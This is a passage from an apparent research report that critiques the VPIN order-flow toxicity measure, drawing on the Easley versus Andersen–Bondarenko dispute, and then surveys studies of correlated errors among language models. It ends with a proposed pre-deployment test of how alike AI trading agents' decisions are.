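Bar length matters because it determines how many separate guesses go into each bucket. Suppose the trades in the last table arrive six times as fast but are otherwise unchanged. They fit into a single one-minute bar, over which the price falls by one cent. The tick rule counts all 1,000 contracts as sales, so the imbalance rises from 0 to 1. Under bulk classification, it rises from 0.14 to 0.68.

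Longer bars also raise VPIN. With bulk classification, Andersen and Bondarenko found average VPINs of about 0.2 for ten-second bars, 0.3 for one-minute bars and 0.45 for five-minute bars. They also calculated the expected imbalance under the tick rule if all bars had the same volume and each were equally likely to count as buying or selling. It is 1 for a bucket with one bar, 0.5 for two bars and 0.25 for ten. An E-mini bucket usually contains eight or nine bars during regular hours, for which their formula gives 0.27, so a tick-rule VPIN of 0.27 is not evidence of one-sided trading.

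Easley and colleagues argue that bar length matters little within a reasonable range, because they judge each VPIN reading by how unusual it is for the same market and settings. They do this by converting VPIN into a percentile of its own distribution. In their E-mini data, 99.1% of values lie below 0.45 and 99.5% lie below 0.50, so the two readings have nearly the same percentile. Percentiles make settings easier to compare, but they don't correct for a burst of fast trading, which raises VPIN above its earlier values whether or not the orders are one-sided. Easley and colleagues also calculated their percentiles from the whole sample, whereas a live monitor would have only past data.

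The bucket size, V, has to be adjusted as trading volume changes. E-mini volume rose from about 970,000 contracts a day in 2006 to more than two million in 2010. A fixed bucket of 36,500 contracts took an average of 22 minutes to fill during regular hours in the quietest month of Andersen and Bondarenko's sample, and four and a half minutes in the busiest. When buckets fill faster, each contains fewer bars, and this alone makes VPIN drift upwards. Andersen and Bondarenko correct for this by resetting V each day to one fiftieth of average daily volume over the previous month. Ke and Lin show that VPIN also becomes unstable when buckets are small or informed trades are rare.

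A smaller number of buckets, n, makes VPIN respond faster but also vary more by chance. Suppose every bucket has had an imbalance of 0.2 and trading suddenly becomes completely one-sided. With n at 50, each new bucket raises VPIN by 0.8/50, or 0.016, so it reaches 0.36 after ten buckets. With n at 250, it reaches only 0.23. Easley and colleagues use 250 buckets, which cover about a week, for some of their results. Ten buckets take about 80 minutes at the normal daytime pace and less than ten minutes at the pace of the 2010 crash.

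VPIN depends on the arbitrary choice of where to start counting contracts, because starting a few contracts later moves the edges of every later bucket. Easley and colleagues computed 1,000 versions of VPIN, each starting one minute after the last, and found that they typically differed by about 0.015, compared with an average VPIN of 0.23. Andersen and Bondarenko found larger differences on the day of the flash crash. Using the tick rule and 400 starting points, they got values between 0.52 and 0.56 just before the crash and between 0.66 and 0.74 at the peak. The signed imbalance barely changed in the two versions they compared, because chance differences in opposite directions cancel out when added with their signs.

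In 2011 Easley and colleagues proposed a "VPIN contract" that market makers could use to manage their risks. With differences of this size, two people with slightly different trade records would disagree about what the contract was worth. Andersen and Bondarenko solve this by starting a new bucket at the beginning of each trading day and discarding the unfinished one from the day before. Anyone can then reproduce a day's values from that day's trades, the previous 50 buckets and the bucket size.

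### What the inputs leave out

No choice of settings can make VPIN reveal who traded, how many traders there were, or why they traded.

For detecting lockstep, the most serious gap is that VPIN doesn't account for the number of traders, and a few large traders can produce a big imbalance by chance. If ten independent traders each buy or sell 100 contracts, the imbalance in a bucket of 1,000 has a standard deviation of 32%. If 1,000 agents trade one contract each, the standard deviation is 3% when they decide independently, but also 32% when their decisions have a correlation of 0.1. VPIN would therefore be about the same for the ten independent traders as for the 1,000 agents in lockstep.

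The reasons for trading are even harder to recover. Easley and colleagues define information broadly, to include anything that affects a price while a market maker holds a position, such as investors suddenly needing to protect themselves against losses. Even by their definition, a high VPIN does not imply that anyone knows what the asset is really worth.

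## Whether VPIN gives warning

Easley and colleagues made two main claims for VPIN: that it reached a record before the crash of 6 May 2010, and that it predicts short-term volatility, meaning the size of price movements in either direction. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko, two finance professors, disputed both in a series of papers up to 2015. Most of their objections would apply equally to a new measure of lockstep computed from order flow.

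### The reading before the crash

In 2011, Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN had captured rising toxicity in the hours and days before the crash. They wrote that VPIN was in the top 10% of its distribution by 11:55 a.m. New York time, in the top 5% by 1:08 p.m., and at its highest level in the history of the E-mini contract by 2:30, two minutes before the mutual fund began to sell. Marcos López de Prado, one of VPIN's inventors, told Bloomberg that it could have given two hours' notice.

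Andersen and Bondarenko recomputed VPIN from every E-mini trade between January 2008 and July 2010, using the inventors' tick rule and one-minute bars. Like the inventors, they found that it rose through the day, from below 0.40 in early trading to about 0.53 just before the crash. But VPIN had exceeded that level on 26 earlier days, about once a month, or 4.3% of the earlier days. It reached its record high only after the crash was over. They tried 400 starting points for the calculation, and VPIN did not reach a record high before the crash with any of them.

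Their sample includes the 2008 financial crisis, which could make the morning of 6 May look calm by comparison. They report that leaving out the most volatile months, from August 2008 to May 2009, did not change their conclusion that VPIN was only mildly elevated.

Easley and colleagues replied that isolated higher readings earlier were irrelevant, because VPIN had stayed above its 99th percentile for more than an hour before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, also checked this claim. The table gives VPIN's percentile among all readings in their sample and the number of earlier days on which it had been higher.

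| Version of VPIN | Percentile at 1:30 p.m. | Earlier days with a higher reading | Percentile at 2:30 p.m. | Earlier days with a higher reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick rule | 95.3 | 71 | 98.5 | 26 |
| Bulk classification | 78.7 | 189 | 94.7 | 49 |

VPIN was not above its 99th percentile at either time, whether computed with the tick rule or with bulk classification. It had spent at least an hour above its 1:30 level on 39 earlier days with the tick rule and on 131 with bulk classification.

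VPIN also reaches high percentiles more often than one might expect. It updates about 50 times a day, so if the top 1% of readings were spread evenly, one would occur every two days. In practice they cluster on fewer days. Andersen and Bondarenko found that bulk VPIN passed its 99th percentile on 3.1% of days, or about eight days a year, and its 90th on 16%. Easley and colleagues had once used the 90th percentile as an example of a level at which regulators might halt trading, but a halt at that level would have stopped the market on about 40 days a year.

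The VIX, a public index, gave an earlier sign of trouble than VPIN did. It uses option prices to measure how volatile traders expect the S&P 500 to be over the next month. Andersen and Bondarenko divided it by its own average over the previous 21 trading days. By 2 p.m. this ratio was close to its 99th percentile, while bulk VPIN was at about its 80th. But they did not present the ratio as a crash detector. In their earlier paper, they had found that none of the indicators they compared, including trading volume and the VIX, clearly showed that volatility was about to erupt. VPIN was high that afternoon, but so were simpler indicators, and a trader who acted on any of them would also have acted on many uneventful days.

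### What remains when the labels are random

Both sides agree that volatile trading tends to follow a high VPIN, but they disagree about why. Busy, volatile hours tend to follow other busy, volatile hours, so anything that rises with current activity, such as the number of trades or the gap between buying and selling prices, will appear to predict volatility. VPIN is useful as a warning only if it improves on predictions made from volume and volatility alone.

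Andersen and Bondarenko tested this with a placebo: they kept the volume of every bar but replaced the buy and sell labels with coin tosses. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be each bar's share of the volume in a bucket, and let each b be +1 or −1 depending on the toss. The signed imbalance is w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w_Qb_Q, where Q is the number of bars. Squaring this sum gives a term w² for each bar, because b² is always 1, plus products of different bars, which average zero because the tosses are independent. The typical size of the imbalance (its root mean square) is therefore:

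Random-label imbalance = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_Q²)

A bucket with ten equal bars gives 0.32, and one with two equal bars gives 0.71. If one of the two bars holds 90% of the volume, the result is 0.91. A bucket with a single bar gives 1. The result changes only with the speed and unevenness of trading, since the formula contains no prices and no information about who bought or sold.

Even so, the placebo behaved much like the real measure. Its correlation with tick-rule VPIN was 0.80 for one-minute bars and 0.85 for five-minute bars. It also rose sharply on the afternoon of the crash, when buckets filled so fast that most contained only one or two pieces of a bar. Their imbalances were close to 1 no matter what people were buying or selling.

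For forecasting, Andersen and Bondarenko mainly used a simpler placebo that depends only on the number of bars in each bucket. The table shows how much of the variation in later price movements each indicator explained by itself.

| Indicator | Next bucket | Next 50 buckets (about a day) |
|---|---|---|
| VPIN, tick rule | 2% | 8% |
| VPIN, random labels | 8% | 27% |
| Trading volume over the past day | 9% | 34% |
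| VPIN, bulk classification | 11% | 39% |
| VIX | 21% | 78% |

Tick-rule VPIN did worse than its own placebo, so the tick rule's buy and sell labels made the forecast less accurate. Adding tick-rule VPIN to a forecast based on volume raised the explained share of variation in the next bucket's volatility only from 8.9% to 9.1%. At a given volume, a higher VPIN was also followed by slightly lower volatility, which is the wrong sign for a warning measure.

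Bulk VPIN did better than both the placebo and volume, but it relies on the size of price changes, which gives it an advantage that has little to do with order flow. Suppose one-minute price changes follow a normal distribution and their volatility doubles. The chance that a bar counts as more than 95% buying or more than 95% selling then rises from 10% to 41%, even if the orders are as balanced as before. Bulk VPIN therefore partly measures recent volatility, which is a good predictor of future volatility.

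The speed of trading stops mattering if every bar contains the same number of contracts. When Andersen and Bondarenko used such bars in the tick-rule version of VPIN, its relationship with volatility reversed. The correlation between VPIN and the VIX was +0.24 with one-minute bars, −0.40 with bars of 1,000 contracts and −0.58 with individual trades. Easley and colleagues argued that such results arise because the tick rule mislabels many single trades in a very fast market. If they were right, correct labels should have restored the positive relationship.

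### The inventors' rejoinder

Easley and colleagues posted a rejoinder in 2012 and published a later version in 2014. They accused their critics of attacking "a methodology we do not advocate" and of disputing conclusions they had never drawn. They added that independent research, and even the critics' own results, showed that VPIN works.

The complaint has some basis. Most of the critique concerns the tick rule, which the inventors had replaced with bulk classification by 2012. In that year's paper, Easley and colleagues also described VPIN only as an indicator of short-term volatility caused by toxic order flow, whereas the VIX covers a month of volatility from every cause. The critics' own table also shows bulk VPIN ahead of trading volume.

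Andersen and Bondarenko answered that their published paper has a long section on bulk classification, and that the journal's editors had helped them get the details needed to reproduce it. They had studied the tick rule because the inventors' claim about the crash was based on it. They also said the inventors had misunderstood the placebo, which is a control and not a rival measure of toxicity.

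The critics have the better case on the crash, because a claim about a record has to be tested with the method that produced the record. The inventors' narrower claim about volatility is reasonable but needs stronger evidence than they offered. A correlation between VPIN and later volatility cannot show that toxic orders caused the volatility unless the analysis also allows for how volatile and busy the market already was.

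The inventors also made a more basic argument, that a trader with private information does not have to start a trade. She can place an order to buy at a set price and wait for somebody to sell to her. Even perfect data would then show that the seller started the trade. Andersen and Bondarenko replied that nobody has a better standard for judging labels than who started the trade, and that the inventors had used it themselves when they tested bulk classification. This is a fair answer about accuracy, but even an accurate label may not show which side had private information. A monitor of AI agents could avoid this problem by using account records, which show whether each agent bought or sold, regardless of who started the trade.

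### VPIN with nearly perfect labels

To find out whether mislabelled trades were to blame, Andersen and Bondarenko used their nearly perfect labels for E-mini trades from February 2006 to March 2011. They first measured how often each rule was wrong.

| Rule | Errors, contract by contract | Errors in bucket totals |
|---|---|---|
| Tick rule, single trades | 11.6% | 2.3% |
| Bulk classification, one-minute bars | 23.2% | 8.3% |
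| Tick rule, one-minute bars | 38.7% | 14.1% |

The errors in the last column are smaller because a purchase labelled as a sale and a sale labelled as a purchase cancel out in the total. Easley and colleagues reached the opposite ranking in a separate paper because they compared unlike figures: the tick rule's errors for single contracts (13.6%) and bulk classification's errors for the totals of whole bars (10.0% or 12.4%, depending on the type of bar).

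Tests on individual stocks gave similar results. According to Andersen and Bondarenko's reply, Chakrabarty, Pascual and Shkilko (2012) tested both rules on hundreds of stocks traded on a NASDAQ platform. The best version of bulk classification mislabelled 20.3% of trades, compared with 9.2% for the tick rule applied to single trades. VPIN correctly identified 91–93% of toxic events when it was based on the tick rule, and 64–70% when it was based on bulk classification.

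The timing of the errors matters more than their number. In the E-mini data, bulk classification became less accurate as volatility rose, and its accuracy dropped sharply just before the crash. It also produced a false daily pattern in which trading was most one-sided near the opening and close and most balanced around midday. Volume and volatility follow a similar pattern, high near the opening and close and low around midday. With correct labels, the imbalance was roughly level for most of the trading day but spiked shortly before the stock market closed.

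Correct labels did not restore the positive relationship with volatility. VPIN computed from them had a correlation of −0.72 with the VIX and fell during the crash.

Selling pressure built up that afternoon, as the signed imbalance showed, but VPIN did not reflect it because the pattern of trading changed. In the late morning and early afternoon, an average of more than 60 contracts in a row traded on the same side before the direction switched. Around the crash, that number dropped below 30 as trades became smaller and buying and selling alternated more often. Shorter runs of buying and selling cancel out more fully within a bucket, so each bucket looked more balanced. The buckets were also filling much faster.

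Because VPIN divides by volume, it can hide large differences in the net amount sold per minute. Suppose sales exceed purchases by 5% of volume in every bucket of 40,000 contracts, a net sale of 2,000. VPIN is 0.05 whether a bucket takes eight minutes to fill or 40 seconds, but buyers have to absorb 250 contracts a minute in the first case and 3,000 in the second. For dangerous lockstep, this rate matters more than the net share of volume.

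Andersen and Bondarenko also repeated the forecasting test with the bucket size adjusted for the growth in trading. Bulk VPIN explained 10% of the variation in price movements over the next five minutes. Realised volatility, calculated from price changes over the previous hour, explained 61%. The two together also explained 61%, and VPIN's estimated contribution was zero to two decimal places.

VPIN could still be useful even if only its extreme readings were informative. One test gave the top 1% of readings a separate effect in a forecast for the next day, but the share of variation explained rose only from 81.97% to 82.00%. With the adjusted buckets, the highest bulk VPIN in the five years moved from the day of the flash crash to 27 February 2007, when the S&P 500 had its largest drop in about four years. Readings like the one just before the 2010 crash occurred about twice a month.

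*Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2015), the published version of this work, concludes that VPIN is unsuitable for measuring toxicity or signalling turbulence. The evidence supports that conclusion for the E-mini but is weaker for thinly traded markets, where a few large orders can dominate a bucket and the pattern of runs may be different. The finding is still discouraging for anyone hoping that better data alone would let VPIN detect lockstep, because VPIN moved in the wrong direction even with nearly perfect data.

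### The Berkeley searches

The largest body of evidence in VPIN's favour comes from computer scientists and mathematicians at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who began their work in 2011 at the suggestion of a CFTC commissioner. In *A Big Data Approach to Analyzing Market Volatility*, Wu, Bethel and colleagues (2013) computed VPIN from about 3 billion trades in 94 futures contracts, from share indices to metals and currencies, between January 2007 and the middle of 2012. They used 16,000 combinations of settings. The settings included the number of buckets in a day, the price used to represent each bar, and how long to watch the market after an alarm.

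Wu and colleagues counted an alarm when VPIN rose above a threshold, then looked for the largest price change between any two trades in the period that followed. If that change was no greater than the average for randomly chosen periods of the same length, the alarm counted as false. Using the largest change captures a crash even if the price recovers quickly. Between 2:32 p.m. and the end of trading on 6 May 2010, for example, the E-mini price fell by only 0.5% overall, but it had been down more than 6% in between.

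With well-chosen settings and a threshold at the 99th percentile, about 7% of alarms were false. Wu and colleagues say that choosing the settings well raised accuracy from 80% to 93%. *Sensitivity Analysis of the VPIN Metric*, a later poster from the same laboratory, used a more systematic search for settings and reduced false alarms from 20% to 2%.

These results are much better than chance. A period picked at random would be more volatile than average less than half the time, because a few very volatile periods pull the average up. But above-average volatility is much milder than a crash, and an alarm could predict it just because volatility tends to persist. Andersen and Bondarenko showed this with the S&P 500 by using the current day's volatility as the alarm, without any tuning. When volatility was above its 80th percentile, the volatility that followed was below average only 3.0% of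 the time. That share fell to 1.2% above the 90th percentile and to zero above the 95th.

Wu, Bethel and colleagues (2014), in *Testing VPIN on Big Data*, objected that the zeros came from cases with no alarms, where no false-alarm rate exists. That seems to be a misreading. If the 95th percentile comes from the sample's own days, as Andersen and Bondarenko's description implies, then 5% of those days must lie above it. The objection also doesn't apply to the 3.0% and 1.2% figures, which are both below 7%. Wu and colleagues argue more convincingly that their 94 contracts are a harder and more varied test than one share index. Andersen and Bondarenko accept that this may be true.

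The two teams also disagreed about how often VPIN raises an alarm. Wu and colleagues counted fewer than 20 alarms per contract over 66 months with a threshold at the 99th percentile, because they sensibly treated a cluster of high readings as one event. But in their own results, the count depended heavily on the settings. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, good settings gave about 40 alarms and randomly chosen ones about 140.

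This sensitivity is the main weakness of the Berkeley results. The 7% false-alarm rate comes from the same 66 months of trading used to choose the settings, so it probably understates the rate a new user would get, although averaging over 94 contracts limits the role of luck. In a follow-up from the laboratory, Song, Wu and Simon acknowledge that the settings significantly affect the false-alarm rate. The best settings on the poster use more than 1,500 buckets a day, whereas the inventors used 50, so success with one version is weak evidence that the other works. The search also based the size of each bar on average volume over the whole period, which nobody could have known in 2007.

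A warning system also needs to catch most volatile periods, and a low false-alarm rate does not show that it does. The rate measures only the share of alarms that volatile trading did not follow. A monitor that raised one alarm in five years would have a false-alarm rate of zero if volatile trading followed that alarm, even if it missed every other volatile period.

Andersen and Bondarenko questioned the laboratory's independence because López de Prado was affiliated with it. Wu and colleagues replied that their work began more than a year before he joined and that he had no direct part in their publications on VPIN. The missing comparison with volume and volatility is a more serious problem than the affiliation.

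### Five tests for a new measure

The dispute suggests five tests that a measure of lockstep should pass before anyone relies on it.

1. Control for volume and volatility. First forecast the harm from recent volume and volatility alone, then add the new measure. It should improve forecasts for days that played no part in fitting the model.

2. Run a placebo with random labels. Keep the time and size of every order, choose the sides by coin toss, and recompute the measure many times. Real readings should stand out from placebo readings for the same hour. With AI agents, the toss should decide the side of a whole decision and not of each order. An agent that splits one purchase into 100 orders has made one choice, and 100 separate tosses would make the placebo look far too balanced.

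3. Try several starting points. Shift the edges of the buckets and check whether the alarms stay in the same places. If an alarm disappears when the count starts a few hundred contracts later, it was probably noise.

4. Fix the parameters in advance. Write down the settings, the threshold and the definition of a false alarm before looking at the test data, and report how many combinations were tried along the way. Missed events need a definition too.

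5. Use only data available at the time. This applies to the bucket size, to the percentiles, and to the standard deviation in bulk classification, which the inventors estimated from their whole sample. It applies to the trades as well, since a live monitor would have counted all the stock trades that exchanges cancelled after the 2010 crash.

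## How to estimate the likeness of agents' decisions in advance

Order flow can reveal lockstep only after it has started. People who build or host agents can test for likeness earlier by asking a model the same question many times. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions 1,200 times each, leaving out the passages that contained the answers. On three of the questions, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. If a thousand agents had been running on it, almost all of them would have given the same wrong answers to those questions without communicating.

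### Why raw agreement misleads

The obvious measure of likeness is how often two models give the same answer, but this also rises with their accuracy. If two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81% of the questions, so they agree on at least that many. Two models that are each right only half the time, with equally unrelated mistakes, would agree on 33%.

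Researchers therefore often look only at the questions that both models got wrong. In this example, both pairs would agree on a third of those questions, the rate expected by chance with three wrong options. When the answers are numbers, such as ratings, researchers use residuals instead. A residual is the difference between a model's answer and a reference answer, and two models are alike if their residuals are correlated.

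Subtracting the same reference answer from every agent's answer can by itself make their errors correlate. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events with known outcomes. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from each forecast and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. But all three models' errors on an event contain the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters face events that are as unpredictable as coin tosses, and each forecast is 50% plus an independent mistake with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each mistake has a variance of 0.01, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.26, or 0.96.

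Spiro's models also shared a bias that is harder to explain away. On average, they overestimated the chance that an event would happen by 7 to 14 percentage points.

Estimates of likeness can depend heavily on the measure. For Zhang's stock recommendations, the error correlation was 0.96, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.64. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, given how often each model outputs Buy.

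Trading agents can act in lockstep even without making mistakes, so a test should measure the correlation between their actions, which determines how one-sided their orders will be. It should also measure the correlation between their residuals, which indicates how much of that one-sidedness comes from shared mistakes.

### Copies, sister models and rivals

The largest study of shared mistakes is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used three sets of answers:

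| Source | Models | Items per model | Likeness of errors | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 questions | Same wrong answer 60% of the time | 33% |
| Leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models | 349 | 12,032 questions | Same wrong answer 42% of the time | 13% |
| Ratings of how well a CV fits a job | 20 | 1,800 pairings | Correlation of residuals about 0.65 | 0 |

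More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. According to Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. Having the same maker added only two percentage points. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, having the same maker and having the same underlying design each added seven or eight points. Ross and colleagues similarly found that more capable models made more correlated trading decisions.

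Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had selected applicants independently. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the gap partly reflects raw agreement again, but it shows that using many different models does not guarantee different decisions.

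Chance is a lenient standard for these comparisons, because some wrong answers would tempt anybody. Agreement can also come from errors in the test. Bradley compared 37 models on a test of over 12,000 questions and found seven on which at least 36 models chose the same answer marked wrong. In six of the seven, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, but a test of likeness still needs a carefully checked answer key.

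More recent models still share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best model alone (90.5%). If the models had made independent mistakes at the same average rate, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

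Manrique and colleagues also report that the models cluster by capability rather than by maker, with Claude Opus closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. But they clustered the models by raw agreement, which would group accurate models together even if their mistakes were unrelated. Kim and colleagues' results are better evidence that capable models make similar mistakes.

Copies of one model usually make more similar decisions than different models do. Begin and colleagues, whose simulated prediction market was described earlier, also had four small models separately answer questions about common misconceptions. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models. Ten copies are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2.

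Few populations will have a different model for every agent. If a large population were split evenly among three models, a third of all pairs of agents would still share a model. Begin and colleagues' figures would then give an average correlation of about 0.49 and an effective number of at most 2.0. The limit would be 1.5 if every agent used the same model, so offering customers three models instead of one helps only a little.

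Some of the likeness comes from preference training, in which developers train a model to favour the answers that people or other models ranked higher. Begin and colleagues compared published versions of Tülu 3, an open model, from before and after this training. They found that it raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller Tülu and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger one. They asked about misconceptions that many models may have learned from the same texts, so the correlations could be lower on other subjects.

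### Open-ended answers

Agents also write plans, messages and code, which have no fixed options to compare. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Answers to different requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. For the 25 models the paper covers in detail, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

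Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to different requests are too weak a baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. They compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured therefore comes from the request itself.

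A smaller effect remains. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of Jiang and colleagues' pairs, even with a setting intended to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, and 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river.

People might also choose the river, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time, but neither team compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they collected online. The equivalent comparison for trading agents would be with human traders who see the same news.

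### Temperature and prompts

Owners can make copies of a model less alike by changing settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. The table shows Begin and colleagues' results for ten agents, mostly copies of the same small Llama model.

| Agents | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, temperature 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 71% |
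| Copies, temperature 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 70% |
| Copies, temperature 1.0 | 0.54 | 1.7 | 69% |
| Copies, temperature 1.5 | 0.21 | 3.4 | 62% |
| Copies in a market, same role | 0.60 | 1.6 | 70% |
| Copies in a market, mixed temperatures | 0.45 | 2.0 | 66% |
| Copies in a market, different roles | 0.44 | 2.0 | 73% |
| Ten different models | 0.40 | 2.2 | – |

High temperatures make the copies less alike but also less accurate. Giving each agent a different role in its prompt, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced their likeness almost as much as using different models and did not measurably reduce accuracy. But with a correlation of 0.44, a group of any size would have the variation of at most 2.3 independent agents. The agents in the market experiments also saw the current price before betting, so some of their likeness may have come from reacting to one another.

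Schaeffer and colleagues tested prompts meant to make models' open-ended answers more varied, such as asking a model to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. The most effective prompts reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of different ideas did not rise measurably, and about twice as many answers could not be classified. Different wording is therefore weak evidence that agents have reached different decisions.

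### When wording changes who trades

How alike agents' orders are depends only partly on how alike their models are, because agents can also decide not to trade. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, tested whether the wording of news affects which agents act. Their simulated market had 15 agents, five on each of three small models: Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The agents started with different amounts of cash, up to five shares, and one of four mandates, such as preserving capital or trading opportunistically. In each of 25 rounds, they took turns to buy, sell or hold after seeing the news, the recent price and the size of the best waiting orders. Large standing orders kept the price almost constant, so the experiment measured the agents' decisions and not their effect on prices.

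One announcement said a company was cutting 20% of its staff. The plain version gave the facts, and the explanatory version added likely consequences and described how traders were reacting. Li and Bandyopadhyay ran both versions from the same 30 starting positions, which gave each family of agents 150 chances to trade per version.

| Model | Plain: buys | Plain: sells | Plain: share of orders | Explanatory: buys | Explanatory: sells | Explanatory: share of orders |
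|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 21 | 0 | 17.5% | 112 | 0 | 57.4% |
| Qwen | 5 | 67 | 60.0% | 9 | 51 | 30.8% |
| Llama | 7 | 20 | 22.5% | 4 | 19 | 11.8% |
| Total | 33 | 87 | 100% | 125 | 70 | 100% |

The rewording raised Mistral's share of orders from 17.5% to 57.4%, although Mistral ran a third of the agents in both cases. The market also went from 54 more sales than purchases to 55 more purchases than sales. The models hardly switched between buying and selling, since Mistral agents only bought and Qwen agents mostly sold whichever version they read. But Mistral agents used 14% of their chances to trade after reading the plain version and 75% after reading the explanatory one.

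A simple formula connects the agents to the orders:

Share of orders = share of agents × participation rate / average participation rate

The two shares are equal only if every family participates at the same rate. A rewording that doubled every family's participation would double the number of orders without changing the mix.

The mix of models placing orders can also change with little effect on the balance of buying and selling, so anyone watching only net orders can miss the change. When Li and Bandyopadhyay reworded an announcement that a company was issuing new shares, Qwen's share of orders rose from 3% to 51% and Llama's fell from 79% to 18%. The excess of sales over purchases rose only from 26 orders to 29, because Mistral agents bought more and Llama agents sold less.

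Using several models offered some protection against one-sided trading. When Mistral ran all 15 agents, they responded to the share issue with 159 purchases and no sales. When Qwen ran them, they made 215 sales and no purchases. With the usual mixture of models, trading was completely one-sided in only four of 30 runs.

Li and Bandyopadhyay then ran a larger test with an analysis plan fixed in advance. They wrote six new announcements and ran 1,500 pairs of simulations for each. Each announcement had two versions with the same facts, but one version also included a favourable comment and an unfavourable comment. They then repeated the test with separately written texts. On average, the comments moved 21% of trading decisions from one model family to another in the first test and 14% in the second. The two tests agreed on which families gained for only three of the six announcements, so the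 direction of the change is hard to predict.

The effect on buying was more consistent. The comments cut purchases from 4.6 to 1.3 per market in the first test and from 3.5 to 1.5 in the second, while sales rose slightly. Net buying fell for all six announcements in both tests, mostly because the families reacted in the same direction. Three rival models stopped buying together after reading a balanced pair of comments. The comments also made the announcements longer, which may explain part of the effect. Larger models might react differently.

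An agent's instructions can have a similar effect on whether it trades. After the share issue, Mistral agents told to preserve capital traded in none of 51 chances, while those told to be opportunistic traded in 26 of 41. All of the Mistral agents' orders were purchases, so the instructions changed how often they traded but not which side they took.

Private information may do more to make agents' decisions differ. Li and Bandyopadhyay cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language-model agents relied more on private information, and followed others less, than human professionals did. None of these studies varied agents' memory on its own. Memory could make agents less alike if they have had different experiences, or more alike if they all remember the same crash.

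Zhang's live recommendations show a similar pattern. Sell made up 27.5% of DeepSeek's calls and 1.8% of Claude's, but most of DeepSeek's Sell calls came when at least one of the other models made no call on the same stock. Agents following these models could therefore buy almost unanimously on one day, and on another day only those following DeepSeek might sell.

A test has to record how often each kind of agent trades and what prompts those trades, because a count of installed models does not measure the diversity of the orders sent.

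### A test before deployment

1. **Write the scenarios.** Prepare at least 100 situations that the agents could meet, including good news, bad news, false reports, falling prices and days without news. Write several versions of each with the same facts. Use invented companies, so that the models cannot remember what happened next.

2. **Run each agent many times.** Use the same model, prompt, tools, temperature and memory as in deployment, and do not let agents see one another. Record a purchase as +1, a sale as −1 and no trade as 0, along with the size of the order. Do not rely on the reasons that agents give: in one of Li and Bandyopadhyay's experiments, Mistral agents gave 41 differently worded reasons for 41 purchases.

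Running each scenario more times makes it possible to detect weaker correlations. With 100 scenarios and two runs of each, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.1. With 50 runs of each, it is about 0.003, which is small enough to detect the correlation of 0.01 that matters in very large populations.

3. **Calculate residuals.** Subtract a reference action from each agent's action. The reference can come from the known value of an invented asset or from human traders who received the same information. Do not subtract the agents' own average in each scenario, because that would remove the shared behaviour that the test is looking for.

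4. **Calculate pairwise correlations.** Compare every pair of agents across the scenarios, once for actions and once for residuals. For copies of one model, the correlation between actions is the variance of the scenario averages divided by the total variance. Suppose a model buys 90% of the time in half of the scenarios and sells 90% of the time in the other half. Its averages are +0.8 and −0.8, with a variance of 0.64, and the total variance is 1, so the correlation is 0.64. If a higher temperature changed 90% to 70%, the correlation would fall to 0.16.

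5. **Calculate the effective number.** Average the correlations over all pairs in the planned population, including pairs of copies, and apply the formula for the effective number. For 1,000 copies of the model in step 4, the result is 1.6 at the lower temperature and 6.2 at the higher one. Report the average action and participation rate for each scenario as well, to catch any constant leaning.

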